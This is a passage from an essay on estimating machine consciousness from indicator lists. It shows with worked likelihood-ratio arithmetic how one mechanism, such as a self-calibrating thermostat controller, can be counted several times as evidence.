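Our opinions about devices also affect the likelihood ratio. Self-modelling is strong evidence of consciousness only if it is rare among unconscious systems. If every self-calibrating controller models itself and none is conscious, self-modelling is common among unconscious systems, so it is weak evidence. Someone who is sure that these controllers are unconscious will therefore count her intuition about small devices twice, by starting with a low probability of consciousness and by giving the evidence a low likelihood ratio.

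### Counting one mechanism several times

Anyone using a list of indicators also risks counting the same evidence twice, because different theories often describe one mechanism in different words. Shiller and colleagues compare this to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it.

The estimating controller predicts its next reading, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects its estimate of the outside temperature. On a literal reading, that short procedure meets four of the 14 indicators in the 2023 list:

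- It feeds its earlier estimate back into the next calculation, which is recurrence.
- It corrects the estimate by means of prediction errors, which is predictive coding.
- It interprets its readings with a model of what causes them, which is generative perception.
- It predicts how the heater command will affect the sensor, which is a model of how outputs affect inputs.

Suppose that each of the four indicators has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 3⁴ = 81, which would raise a starting probability of 10% to 90%, and one of 0.1% to 7.5%. But an engineer who knows that the controller runs this procedure already knows that it has all four properties, whether or not it is conscious, so once she has counted the procedure as evidence, the four indicators add no further evidence.

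She can count the separate facts by removing one part at a time. If she freezes the estimate of the outside temperature, the recurrence, the predictive coding and the generative perception all disappear, but the controller still predicts the effect of its heater. The four indicators therefore depend on about two separable parts, and a combined ratio of 9 is easier to defend than 81. A ratio of 9 raises a prior of 10% to 50%, and a prior of 0.1% to 0.9%. Even 9 may be too high, since engineers who build one of these parts usually build the other.

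The Digital Consciousness Model reduces this risk by grouping related indicators under a shared subfeature, which limits their combined effect. Grouping does not help when one mechanism counts towards several features, because the model treats features as independent once we know whether the system is conscious. Shiller and colleagues accept that this assumption is unrealistic.

A missing mechanism can also count several times. In Chandaria and colleagues' framework, the seven computational indicators, including a self-model, appear again at the level of physical causal structure, because a program might represent itself while the chip that runs it has no matching physical organisation. The on-off thermostat has no self-model in its program or its wiring, so this one absence counts against it at both levels.
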